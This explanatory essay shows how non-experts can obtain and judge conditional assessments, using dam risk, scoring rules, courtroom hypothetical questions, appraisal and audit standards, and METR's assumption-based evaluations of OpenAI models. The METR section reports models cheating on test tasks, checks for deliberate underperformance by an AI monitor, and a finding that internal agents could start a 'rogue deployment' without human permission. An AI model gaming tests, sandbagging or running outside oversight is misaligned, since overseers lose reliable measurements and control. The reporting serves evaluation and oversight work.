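# Conditional assessments from AI systems and auditors: how non-experts can obtain and judge them

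## What a conditional assessment is and why a non-expert asks for one

A conditional assessment is an answer of the form "if X, then Y" or "if X, then Y has probability p", where X is the condition. For example, a surveyor might write that a house is worth £300,000 if the roof is sound, or an AI system might put the risk from a drug at 2% if the patient's kidneys work normally. The assessor may know a lot about how Y depends on X but nothing about whether X is true.

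Such answers matter most when the party making a decision has to rely on another party's knowledge. The overseer is the person or body that must decide or approve but lacks the expertise to work out the answer alone. The adviser is whoever gives the overseer an answer, whether a human expert, an auditor or an AI system. An auditor is an adviser who is independent of the party under examination and reports on that party's claims or systems.

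### Who supplies what

Suppose a town council asks an engineer how likely an old dam is to fail in the coming year. (All the dam figures are hypothetical.) The engineer has never inspected this dam but knows others of its type, and answers that, with the water level left as it is, failure has probability 15% if there is a leak and 1% if there is none. To get a single figure the council also needs the chance of a leak, which a local inspector puts at 20%. The law of total probability combines the three numbers, weighting each conditional probability by the chance that its condition holds. The bar reads "given":

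P(failure) = P(failure | leak) × P(leak) + P(failure | no leak) × P(no leak)

P(failure) = 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.038, or 3.8%

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, interprets this formula as separating modelling work, which goes into the conditional probabilities, from assumptions about the situation, which go into the weights. In the dam example, different people handle these parts. The engineer supplies the inference, the inspector supplies the best available guess at the facts, and the council does the arithmetic. If a diver later finds a leak, the council can raise its estimate from 3.8% to 15% without going back to the engineer.

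A total alone would also hide disagreements. A second engineer might put the chance of a leak at only 5%, and the chance that a leaking dam fails at 57%, and also arrive at a total of 3.8%. The two engineers would still give very different advice if water appeared at the foot of the dam. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post about work done in 2023 and 2024, recommends conditional questions partly because they show where two experts disagree. The post adds that working through such questions can change an expert's own mind. In its example, someone starts at 10% for an event, thinks through one related event, and gets 13% after recombining the probabilities. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they leave open whether 13% is the better estimate. They do show a lack of coherence, meaning that the stated probabilities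 do not agree with the laws of probability. An overseer can detect this by arithmetic alone.

In logic textbooks, "if A, B" is true unless A is true and B is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) explains that when people are unsure of the facts, this reading makes any conditional with an unlikely condition probably true. On the council's figures, "if the dam leaks, it will fail" would have an 83% chance of being true, mostly because the dam probably has no leak, and "if the dam leaks, it will hold" would have a 97% chance. An adviser could honestly assert either one. A conditional probability avoids this problem because it counts only the cases in which the condition holds. The chance of a leak together with a failure is 3% and the chance of a leak is 20%, so the chance of failure given a leak is 3% divided by 20%, which is the engineer's 15%.

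### Finding a condition true and making it true

The council is now considering lowering the water, and asks the engineer what to expect of a dam with lowered water. This question can be read as asking for an evidential conditional (what to expect of Y on learning that X is true) or an interventional conditional (what to expect of Y if someone makes X true). *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of rain, but setting the barometer to low by hand does not change the weather.

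The mistake is easier to make with dams. Suppose managers in the region notice every leak and lower the water only when they see one. Lowering the water cuts a leaking dam's risk from 15% to 5% and leaves a sound dam's risk at 1%.

| | Leaking dam | Sound dam | Overall, with a 20% chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water left as it is | 15% | 1% | 3.8% |
| Water lowered | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |

The managers' records cover only two of the four combinations. Managers lowered the water behind every leaking dam, and 5% of those dams failed. They left it alone behind every sound dam, and 1% of those failed. The 5% is correct as an evidential conditional, since someone who hears that managers have lowered the water can infer that they saw a leak and should put the risk of failure at 5%. But a council that mistook the difference between 5% and 1% for the effect of lowering the water would leave it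 alone and accept a 3.8% risk of failure, when lowering it would have reduced the risk to 1.8%.

In *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013, first presented in 1995), Galles and Pearl describe the general problem that an observer of other people's actions can't be sure whether an outcome came from the action or from whatever prompted it. The prompting event, here the leak, is a confounder. They represent an action by replacing the rule that normally sets X with the chosen value and leaving everything else unchanged. For the dam, that means replacing "lower the water on seeing a leak" with "lower the water". The chance of a leak then stays at 20%, whereas learning that a manager chose to lower the water would have raised it to 100%. The standard remedy is therefore to calculate the risk separately for leaking and sound dams, then average the results with the 20% and 80% weights,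 as in the last column of the table.

The remedy needs data that the council may not have, since averaging over a confounder requires a record of it. The managers' records also contain no leaking dam whose water was left high, so the 15% figure has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical model or dams in another region. An interventional answer therefore tends to rest more on the adviser's own knowledge than an evidential answer does, and the overseer has less to check it against.

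Researchers who test AI forecasters make the same distinction. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on questions about simulated worlds, because the real world has only one timeline. The researchers run each world forward many times from the same starting point. For an evidential question, which they call a "natural conditional", the right answer is the share of runs with Y among those in which X happened to occur. For an interventional question, they run the world with and without the intervention and compare the results. The same ambiguity affects betting markets on policy choices. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses the blogger Dynomight's complaint that prices in such markets show correlation rather than the effect of each choice.

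### Facts taken as given

Many conditional assessments attach no probability to the condition. A stipulated assumption is a claim that the conclusion depends on and that the adviser takes as given without checking. It is a kind of supposition, which Eva, Shear and Fitelson's *Four Approaches to Supposition* describes as a proposition that people accept provisionally, for the sake of argument.

Suppose the dam did have a leak, and a contractor reports having repaired it. The engineer writes, "Assuming the contractor's report is true, the risk of failure is 1%." This may be correct, but to get the total risk from the law of total probability, the council also needs the chance that the report is false and the risk if it is. If there is a 10% chance that the leak is still there, and the risk in that case is 15%, the total is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%. A council that remembers only the 1%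 forgets the condition and underestimates the risk by more than half. Fauriat finds that conditions are lost in the same way wherever specialists pass results down a chain. The thermal expert's output becomes the structural expert's input, and each handover, in his words, "converts a conditional output into an unconditional input".

Part of the remedy is to distinguish "the contractor says the leak is repaired" from "the leak is repaired". The risk is 2.4% given the first and 1% given the second. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a proposed AI adviser that only estimates the probability of a statement given a context. Its training data would record most ordinary sources as claims that somebody made, and would reserve plain factual form for measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth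 the system has to estimate. The paper sets out requirements for this sorting but does not yet supply an algorithm. It defines an honest adviser as one whose probabilities are calibrated (events it puts at 15% happen about 15% of the time) and who does not choose answers for their effects. Such an adviser can still be wrong if it lacks data or computing power.

### Scoring an honest probability

Human advisers do often care about the effects of their answers. An engineer who fears blame may overstate a risk, and one who wants the next contract may understate it. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, had a related worry about weather forecasters. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that systems for grading forecasts led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they announced something other than what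 they expected. He proposed a score that gives them no reason to. In its usual modern form the Brier score of a forecast f is (f − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. (Brier added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the number.)

Suppose the engineer believes that a leaking dam has a 15% chance of failing, but is tempted to say 5% to please the council. If the dam fails, the 5% forecast scores 0.9025 and the 15% forecast scores 0.7225. If it holds, they score 0.0025 and 0.0225. Given the engineer's belief, the expected score is 0.1375 for saying 5% and 0.1275 for saying 15%. Saying 25% also gives 0.1375. For a believed probability q and a stated probability f, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The adviser controls only (f − q)², which is smallest when f equals q. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in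 binary prediction models* (2025) calculates the same penalty, 0.01, for misstating a probability by ten percentage points.

Other plausible scoring rules fail this test. If the council graded forecasts by the distance between f and y, the engineer would expect a score of 0.255 for the honest answer and a better score, 0.15, for saying that a leaking dam can't fail. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report has the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the theory and includes a theorem that extends the property to conditional forecasts. If the engineer gives one probability for a leaking dam and another for a sound one, and the council scores whichever turns out to apply, the engineer gets the best expected score by getting both conditional probabilities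 right.

The incentive to be honest can be weak. Shading the 15% down to 5% adds 0.01 to the engineer's expected penalty if the dam leaks. The chance of a leak is one in five, so before anyone knows whether the dam leaks, the expected increase is only 0.002, and a grateful client may easily be worth more than that. Raw scores also mislead when advisers answer different questions. Honest forecasts average 0.1275 on leaking dams and 0.0099 on sound ones, because sound dams are easier to predict. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting only the excess, (f − q)², which they can compute because their repeated runs provide an estimate of q.

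The problem is harder when the forecast affects what happens. The council has a decision rule, a way of choosing an action based on the adviser's predictions, perhaps "lower the water if the risk of leaving it exceeds 2%". An engineer who knows the rule can adjust the forecast to cross the threshold, and once the council has lowered the water, nobody will see what would have happened had it stayed high.

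### What the overseer may be unable to judge

An overseer who receives a conditional assessment may be unable to tell whether the condition holds, whether the conclusion follows from it, or whether the adviser chose the right condition.

The council can often ask someone else, such as a diver, to check whether the dam leaks. This works less well when the only people with access to the facts are the people under examination. The 15% estimate is harder to check, because one dam in one year is almost no test of it. If the leaking dam holds, that would be unsurprising whether the true risk was 5% or 40%. The council would need a long record of the engineer's forecasts on similar dams, or another expert, whom it would be no better able to judge.

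A badly chosen condition can do harm even when every statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who knows that a match is off because all the players have flu, but says "If it rains, the match will be cancelled". The speaker believes this, but the listener concludes that the match depends on the weather. Ordinary listeners can sometimes notice that a condition is irrelevant. *If Probable, Then Acceptable* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2025) draws on psychological experiments in which people judged statements of the form "if A, then B" both by how probable B is given A and by whether A has any bearing on B. "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working" sounds odd to most people, however reliable the TV is. They can tell because they know from everyday life that socks don't affect televisions, but a councillor has no such knowledge of whether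 the water pressure inside an earth dam affects its safety.

An omitted condition is even harder to notice. If the engineer thought about leaks but never about a flood running over the top of the dam, nothing in the figures of 15% and 1% will show it. Fauriat's central claim is that whatever lies outside the chosen conditions is missing from the assessment entirely, so it does not even widen the error bars. He suggests that non-specialists ask under what conditions a number holds, what would change it, how it is most likely to be wrong and what the expert deliberately left out. A council could ask these questions without knowing any engineering, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The last question, though, can reveal only omissions that the engineer knows about.

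Lawyers, appraisers and accountants have long held that an adviser should state every assumption so that someone else can check it. Economists and statisticians who study forecasting rely more on rewards for accuracy, designed so that an adviser gains nothing by distorting the truth. Others think the overseer should ask many related questions and look for answers that cannot all be true. Supporters of debate would have human or AI advisers argue against each other and expose each other's mistakes. Sceptics reply that each of these methods relies on something the overseer must already be able to judge, so the overseer's ignorance limits them all.

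## Expert opinions on stated assumptions in courts, appraisal and accounting

One reason to ask an expert to state the assumed facts, and to answer only for what follows from them, is that the expert may not know whether those facts are true. A doctor may know what a fall can do to a spine but not whether a particular man fell. Jurors who have listened to the witnesses can decide that at least as well as she can. If she just says that the fall caused his injury, she has also decided which witnesses to believe, and nobody can see that she has done so. Listing the facts she assumes lets the jurors check them, and most will be ordinary matters, such as how far the man fell and when the pain began.

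The list also reduces what the non-expert has to take on trust. The jurors still rely on the doctor to say whether the fall caused the injury, but not to establish that the fall happened. When a listed fact turns out to be false, everyone knows which opinion depended on it. When the advice proves wrong, the list helps to show whether the expert reasoned badly or the client supplied bad facts. Courts, property appraisers and accountants all built rules on this idea, and all of them had to decide who is responsible for the list.

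### The hypothetical question

English judges gave an early version of the courts' reasoning in 1843, after Daniel M'Naghten shot the prime minister's secretary and was acquitted on the ground of insanity. The House of Lords asked the judges whether a doctor who had never met an accused man, but had sat through the trial, could give an opinion on his state of mind. Most of them answered that strictly he could not, because he would first have to decide whether the testimony was true, which was the jury's job.

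The hypothetical question avoids this difficulty. A lawyer lists facts that have some support in the evidence and asks the expert for an opinion that assumes they are true. Suppose a man sues his employer over a broken vertebra. His lawyer asks a doctor to assume that he was 40, had no earlier back trouble, fell one metre from a ladder and felt pain within the hour. The lawyer then asks whether the fall probably broke the bone, and the doctor says yes.

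The jurors then have to decide whether those facts are true. If they find that the pain began the day before the fall, the doctor's opinion doesn't apply to the man in this case, even though she made no mistake. Judges in California instruct jurors to consider whether the assumed facts are true when deciding how much weight to give such an opinion. If there is no evidence for an essential fact, the judge can keep the opinion from the jury.

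A small departure from the assumed facts is harder to deal with. Suppose the jurors conclude that the man fell 80 centimetres, not a metre. Whether the doctor's opinion still holds is a medical question, and she has answered it only for a metre. The opposing lawyer can fill this gap in cross-examination by asking whether her opinion would be the same if the man had fallen 80 centimetres, or if he had seen someone about back pain a week earlier. If she says the earlier visit would change her mind, the two sides may have no medical disagreement left, only a dispute about whether the visit happened. If she says it would make no difference, the jurors don't need to settle that dispute to assess her opinion.

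The wording of a question can also carry an assumption. The advisory committee's notes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence give the example of a dead man's will. A lawyer may not ask an expert simply whether the man had the capacity to make a will, since the expert may have the wrong legal test in mind. The lawyer may ask whether the man could understand the extent of his property, know who his natural heirs were and form a rational plan for dividing the property. Jurors could agree with every fact the expert listed and still misunderstand the opinion if the expert and the judge meant different things by "capacity".

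Judges have not always checked the factual basis of expert opinions carefully. *(Partial) Clarity* (Imwinkelried, 2022) cites a 2021 report in which the advisory committee complained that "many courts" left it to jurors to decide whether an expert had relied on sufficient facts. Since December 2023, the party calling the expert has had to persuade the judge first that the expert more likely than not did so. But judges are non-experts too. The federal judge Alex Kozinski wrote in 1995 that they are "largely untrained in science" and no match for the witnesses whose testimony they review.

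### Slanted questions and the American reform

The hypothetical question lets the jury check the expert's facts but not the expert's reasoning. In 1901 Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, asked how jurors can choose between disagreeing experts when their statements are "each founded upon an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Giving both experts the same facts doesn't help, because they disagree about what follows from them. Hand proposed that an expert or board chosen by neither side should advise the jury on the general propositions that applied to the case. This advice would still have been conditional, but the parties' lawyers would no longer have controlled it.

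Most critics attacked lawyers' control over the hypothetical question. Hand later called the question a "grotesque wen on the fair face of justice" (a wen is a cyst). John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence American courts relied on for decades, described it as "misused by the clumsy and abused by the clever". A lawyer could write the question so that only one answer was possible, and the jury would hear that answer as the expert's view of the real case. Wigmore also complained that it had "artificially clamped the mouth of the expert witness". A doctor who privately thought the assumed facts gave a false picture still had to answer the question as put.

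The advisory committee's notes to Rule 705 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, repeat several of these complaints. Critics thought the hypothetical question was complex and slow, encouraged partisan bias, and gave lawyers a chance for "summing up in the middle of the case". A lawyer could effectively make a closing speech by reciting assumed facts in a favourable order, then have an expert witness, such as a doctor, agree with it.

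The reform made the question optional. Under Rule 705, unless the court orders otherwise, an expert may state an opinion and the reasons for it without first testifying to the underlying facts. The expert may still have to disclose those facts on cross-examination. Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a study guide current to November 5, 2026, gives the example of a fire investigator who may testify that a fire was arson without first describing the burn patterns, which the defence can ask about afterwards. Lawyers can still use the older method, as Carolina Academic Press' *Opinion Based on Admitted Evidence ("Record Facts")* (2018) points out, but the federal rules don't require it.

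*Rule 703* of the Federal Rules of Evidence widened what an expert may rely on. The committee's notes list three sources: what the expert observed firsthand, what the expert learned at trial (from a hypothetical question or the testimony, for example), and, in the largest change, what others told the expert beforehand. A Harvard Wiki page on the rule notes that experts may rely on hearsay if experts in their field reasonably rely on that kind of information, and raises the question of who decides whether they do. Since 2000, the side that calls the expert has generally been allowed to tell the jury about otherwise inadmissible facts behind the opinion only if their help in evaluating it substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. Jurors may therefore hear a conclusion without hearing everything it rests on, which the hypothetical question was meant to prevent.

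The committee anticipated the objection that this was unfair to the opposing side. It replied that a cross-examiner need bring out only the facts that hurt the opinion. It admitted that this works only if the cross-examiner knows those facts in advance, and said he could learn them through discovery, the exchange of information before trial. Discovery rules now usually require an expert hired for a civil case to supply a written report with the facts or data considered. The expert therefore still lists his assumptions, but the first person to read them is now the opposing lawyer, who probably has his own expert to help. This is sensible if the opponent is competent and well funded. A poor defendant facing the fire investigator may have been better off under the old rule, when the jury heard about the burn patterns whether or not anyone on his side thought to ask.

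Rule 706 also allows something close to Hand's proposal, letting a judge appoint an expert whom either side may cross-examine. The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence describe such appointments as relatively infrequent and record a worry that the experts "acquire an aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled". Jurors who can't judge between two hired experts also can't judge an appointed one, and they may be less inclined to scrutinize that expert's opinion.

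### Uncertain facts and false ones in appraisal

An appraiser's client usually reads the report with no cross-examiner present, so the report itself has to include the necessary warnings. In the United States, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) distinguish two kinds of unusual premise. An extraordinary assumption is an uncertain premise that could change the appraiser's conclusions if it proved false. A hypothetical condition is a premise that the appraiser knows to be false on the valuation date but adopts for the sake of analysis.

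Suppose a plot of land where a petrol station once stood would sell for $500,000 if its soil were clean. If nobody has tested the soil, an appraiser can value the plot at $500,000 on the extraordinary assumption that the soil is clean. If a test has already found petrol in the ground, and the owner wants to know what the plot would be worth without it, the appraiser can give the same figure on the hypothetical condition that the soil is clean.

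Both reports contain the words "worth $500,000 if the soil is clean", but a lender should respond to them differently. The first is a reason to order a soil test before lending. The second values the plot as if its soil were clean when it is not, and the plot as it stands is worth something like $380,000. The lender could not tell which situation applied from the conditional alone, because an appraiser could write "if the soil is clean" while thinking it likely, having no idea, or knowing it to be false.

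Under USPAP, an appraiser needs a reasonable basis for an extraordinary assumption. A hypothetical condition needs no such basis, since everyone involved should know it is false, but the appraiser may use one only where the assignment clearly requires it for legal purposes, reasonable analysis or comparison. A common example is valuing a house as if a planned extension were already finished. When using either, the appraiser must state it clearly and conspicuously in the report, along with the fact that its use might have affected the results.

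From that last statement, the lender learns that the soil matters, but not whether contamination would take $5,000 or $400,000 off the price. The appraiser also doesn't have to say how likely contamination is. The lender needs both figures to work out an overall value, as the council did with the dam.

### What accountants say about forecasts and projections

Accountants who report on a company's financial future have a harder version of this problem, because many of the assumed events have not happened yet. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, covers this work in ISAE 3400, printed in its *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022). Under ISAE 3400, a "forecast" rests on best-estimate assumptions, meaning what managers expect to happen and to do. A "projection"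 rests at least partly on hypothetical assumptions, about events that managers do not necessarily expect. A bakery makes a forecast when it works out next year's profit from its current plans, and a projection when it works out what would happen if it won a supermarket contract.

The auditor then gives separate answers about the different parts.

| Part of the projection | What the auditor checks | What the auditor reports |
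|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate assumptions | The source and reliability of the evidence for them | Having found no reason to think them an unreasonable basis |
| Hypothetical assumptions | That they suit the purpose and are not clearly unrealistic | The assumptions themselves, as conditions of the conclusion |
| Calculation | The arithmetic and its internal consistency | A positive opinion that it follows from the assumptions |
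| Future results | Nothing, since they have not happened | A warning that they will probably differ |

In the model report, the auditor writes that "nothing has come to our attention which causes us to believe" that the assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the figures. Accountants call this negative assurance, and its value depends on how hard the auditor looked for problems. The auditor gives a direct opinion on the calculation, stating that the figures are "properly prepared on the basis of the assumptions". The IAASB explains the difference by the evidence available. An auditor can redo a calculation, but the evidence for an assumption about next year is itself partly speculation. An auditor who finds that evidence strong enough may also give positive assurance on the assumptions.

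In a report on a projection, the sentence about a reasonable basis ends with "assuming that" and the hypothetical assumptions. The report also warns that even if the assumed events occur, results are still likely to differ from the projection, because other expected events often fail to happen. Checking the named condition is therefore not enough, since the bakery could win its contract and still miss its projected profit if the price of flour doubles.

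The American counterpart, AT-C 305 from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), asks accountants to go further. After a full examination, they give a positive opinion that the assumptions are "suitably supported" and provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. For a projection, they give the same opinion "given" the hypothetical assumptions, which need no support of their own. The AICPA also generally confines projections to the company and outsiders negotiating directly with it, such as a bank considering a loan, because those readers can question the managers about the assumptions. Members of the public thinking of buying shares cannot, so they should normally get a forecast instead.

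ISAE 3400 remains in force, and the IAASB is not revising it. In November 2026 the IAASB's *Work Plan* listed seven current projects, none on prospective financial information. The closest item in its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) is information gathering about other specialised assurance work. In the United States, Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA's board intends to update its core attestation standards, the general rules on which AT-C 305 builds.

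### When a decisive fact is missing from the list

The man with the broken vertebra might have taken steroid tablets for years to control his asthma. Long use of such tablets can thin the bones, and a weakened vertebra can break when someone lifts a box. In that case, the jurors would be misled even if the doctor's answer about a healthy man who fell from a ladder was correct and every fact on the lawyer's list was true. They would have no reason to wonder about asthma tablets. Stating the assumptions lets non-experts check the ones listed, but they lack the knowledge to notice what is missing.

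Courts reply that the opponent will notice the gap. The employer's lawyer can obtain the medical records, show them to another doctor and include the tablets in a question on cross-examination. This is a good reply for a trial with two well-prepared sides, but a weak one when the adviser has no opponent, as is usual for someone reading an appraisal. It also implies that the jurors could not have found the gap alone.

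Appraisers rely mainly on their own competence and their duty to disclose assumptions. Both help with assumptions an appraiser is aware of making, but an appraiser who never learns that a plot once held a petrol station will not think to list clean soil as an assumption. A lender can pay a second appraiser to review the report, but then has to rely on that appraiser's knowledge.

Accountants have gone furthest in making the adviser responsible for the list of assumptions. Under ISAE 3400, the auditor must know the business well enough to judge whether managers have identified all the significant assumptions, and must consider whether they have accounted for the consequences of the hypothetical ones. The IAASB gives the example of a company that assumes its sales will outgrow its factory. Suppose the bakery makes 50p on each loaf and projects a profit of £75,000 from sales of 150,000 loaves.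 The arithmetic is correct, but the projection is wrong because the oven can bake only 120,000 loaves. Without a second oven the bakery can earn at most £60,000, and with one it must subtract the oven's cost. An auditor responsible only for what follows from the stated assumptions could sign off on the projection, but an auditor following ISAE 3400 has to ask whether the oven can bake enough loaves.

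The auditor must also refuse the work, or withdraw, if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic. If the company does not properly disclose what depends on a highly sensitive assumption, the auditor must issue a qualified or adverse opinion or withdraw. These duties depart a long way from the pure view that experts should answer only for the inference, and they make the view more defensible. Accountants accept some responsibility for whether the right assumptions are included, though they do not guarantee that the assumptions will come true.

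Auditors rely partly on the word of the people they are examining. They must obtain a written statement from managers that the significant assumptions are complete. This makes it easier to hold managers to account for deliberately omitting an assumption, but it can't reveal one they never thought of. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has similarly based some of its conclusions on assertions by the companies that built the models.

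Readers seem to respond to a condition when the adviser draws attention to it. In an experiment by Bamber and Stratton (1997), bank loan officers judged a borrower riskier when the auditor's report highlighted an uncertainty about the company. But loan officers read such reports as part of their job, and the report stated the uncertainty explicitly, so the result may not apply to non-experts or to unstated conditions.

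Mock jurors have had more trouble with problems that nobody pointed out. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) had 248 adults eligible for jury service read about a trial in which an expert testified about a psychological study that was either sound or had a flaw. Readers rated the study lower than the sound version when it had no control (comparison) group, but not when it had a confounder or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results. In a later experiment, Austin and Kovera (2015) found that cross-examination could teach jurors about a missing control group.

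These experiments concerned flaws in research, not facts left out of a hypothetical question. The omission of the asthma tablets would probably be harder to spot than a missing control group. People can learn once that studies need comparison groups, but the facts that matter differ between a case about a broken bone and one about a bakery. The cross-examination that helped also used questions written by someone who already understood the flaw. An overseer without such a person can at least do what the accountants do and ask the adviser to take responsibility for anything missing from the list, as well as for the conclusions drawn from it.

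## Audits of AI companies that rest on stated assumptions

An outside evaluator can learn a lot about an AI model by giving it tasks, but not how the company trained the model, whether staff know how to get better performance from it, or what problems they have noticed. The evaluator usually has to take the company's word on these points. METR asks companies for written assertions and draws conclusions that hold if the assertions are true. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models.

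### Five assertions taken as true

METR stated its assumptions most openly in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR assessed whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could acquire the resources to run independently of humans and avoid being shut down. It concluded that the risk of either was low if progress stayed on trend.

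METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on November 5, received the most important answers on November 10, and gave OpenAI a draft report on November 14. METR did not verify the answers, and wrote that it would "assume they are true for the purposes of this assessment". The table paraphrases METR's five key assumptions and the assertions OpenAI made to support them.

| What METR assumed | What OpenAI asserted |
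|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and no direct training pressure pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning |
| There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to underperform on purpose or tamper with tests | The measured capabilities fit the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
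| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | No known evidence directly contradicted the core results, and OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy opportunity to sabotage evidence gathering, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight |
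| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper bound were reasonable | OpenAI had shared related confidential information |

A reader with no technical knowledge can compare the two columns. METR assumed that training gave the model no incentive to hide information, but OpenAI ruled out only direct pressure to hide one kind of information. Some of the assertions are only that OpenAI had no contradictory evidence or no particular reason for concern, which could be true because nobody had looked. From the last assertion, the public learns only that METR saw something and found it good enough.

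The reader can also ask what would follow if an assertion were false. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that greatly improved the model's performance, METR's measurement would be too low, and so would any forecast based on it. If the confidential information alone were wrong, the forecast would be in doubt but the measurement would be unaffected. As with the contractor's report on the dam, calculating the total risk would require the probability that each assertion is false and the risk if it is, and METR gives neither.

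METR gathered some evidence of its own by having its staff and an AI monitor examine 81 records of the model at work, including its written reasoning, for signs of deliberate underperformance. The monitor flagged seven runs, all of them false alarms. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning that showed such underperformance. METR thought significant tampering was unlikely but described its evidence as weak.

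### From a test score to a six-month forecast

The forecast starts from the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR gave the model 170 software tasks and defined each task's length as its estimate of how long a skilled person would take. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

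To project this forward, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a plausible time horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR then treated the model as if it had existed 60 days before its release, since OpenAI might have been using something similar internally, and extended each growth rate into the future. For each date it took the 97.5th percentile, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the starting figure. METR believed most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

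The step from 20 hours to low risk relies more on judgement. METR reasoned that a model with a time horizon below 20 hours would fail more than half of the tasks that take an expert longer than that, and that AI systems do worse in messy real situations than on tests. It therefore thought AI was unlikely to speed up research tenfold. All of this was conditional on no exceptional breakthrough in algorithms and no especially large increase in computing power. METR did not estimate how likely that condition was to hold. OpenAI might have known its own plans for computing power, but nobody in November could check that no breakthrough would come by April.

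The starting figure also depended on how METR scored the tests. In 14 of 385 runs the model cheated by getting a passing result without doing the task as intended, and METR counted those runs as failures. METR also found seven faulty tasks. It published the time horizon under other treatments and said that none of them would change its conclusion. The last column below is a rough calculation, not made by METR, that raises the April forecast in proportion to the starting figure.

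| Treatment | Time horizon | April 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2h 42m | 13h 25m |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3h 28m | about 17h |
| Cheating counts as success | 3h 50m | about 19h |
| Faulty tasks removed and cheating counts as success | about 5h 15m | about 26h |

The forecast stays under 20 hours with either change alone but exceeds 20 hours with both. The safety margin therefore depended partly on scoring choices, and readers can see this only because METR published the alternatives. This doesn't refute METR, which had good reasons to count cheating as failure and thought that even 20 hours was below the danger level.

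### What happened to the forecast

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a measured time horizon of 6 hours 30 minutes, well below the projection. The figures are not strictly comparable, because METR (2026) changed its test in January. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured time horizon rose to 3 hours 57 minutes on the new test.

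The next result was much harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, still below the 13 hours 25 minutes projected for April. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Both figures were far above 20 hours, but METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, counting cheating as success had added little more than an hour to the estimate.

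Other evidence suggests that METR underestimated what models could do on some long tasks. METR gave rebuilding a video game by playing with it as an example of a task over 20 hours that models would probably still fail. But its *Progress Report March* (2026) describes AI agents completing projects that would take human experts days or weeks in cases where progress is easy to check, as it is when rebuilding an existing program.

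The conclusion about research speed has held up better. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately estimated in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of just under two. That is far below ten, although Anthropic is a different company. An overseer who had kept only METR's "low risk" conclusion would have been right so far, but one who had kept only "under 20 hours" could not now tell whether it came true.

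### Who decides what the public reads

METR first used an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Readers could not examine the answers closely. Sato, replying for METR on the forum LessWrong, listed the checklist's specific language among the redactions and said that no redaction affected the conclusions. The table of assumptions in the November report was therefore an improvement.

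OpenAI still had to approve that report before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR described a plan to assess whole companies and not only single models. It published the result, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human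 knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

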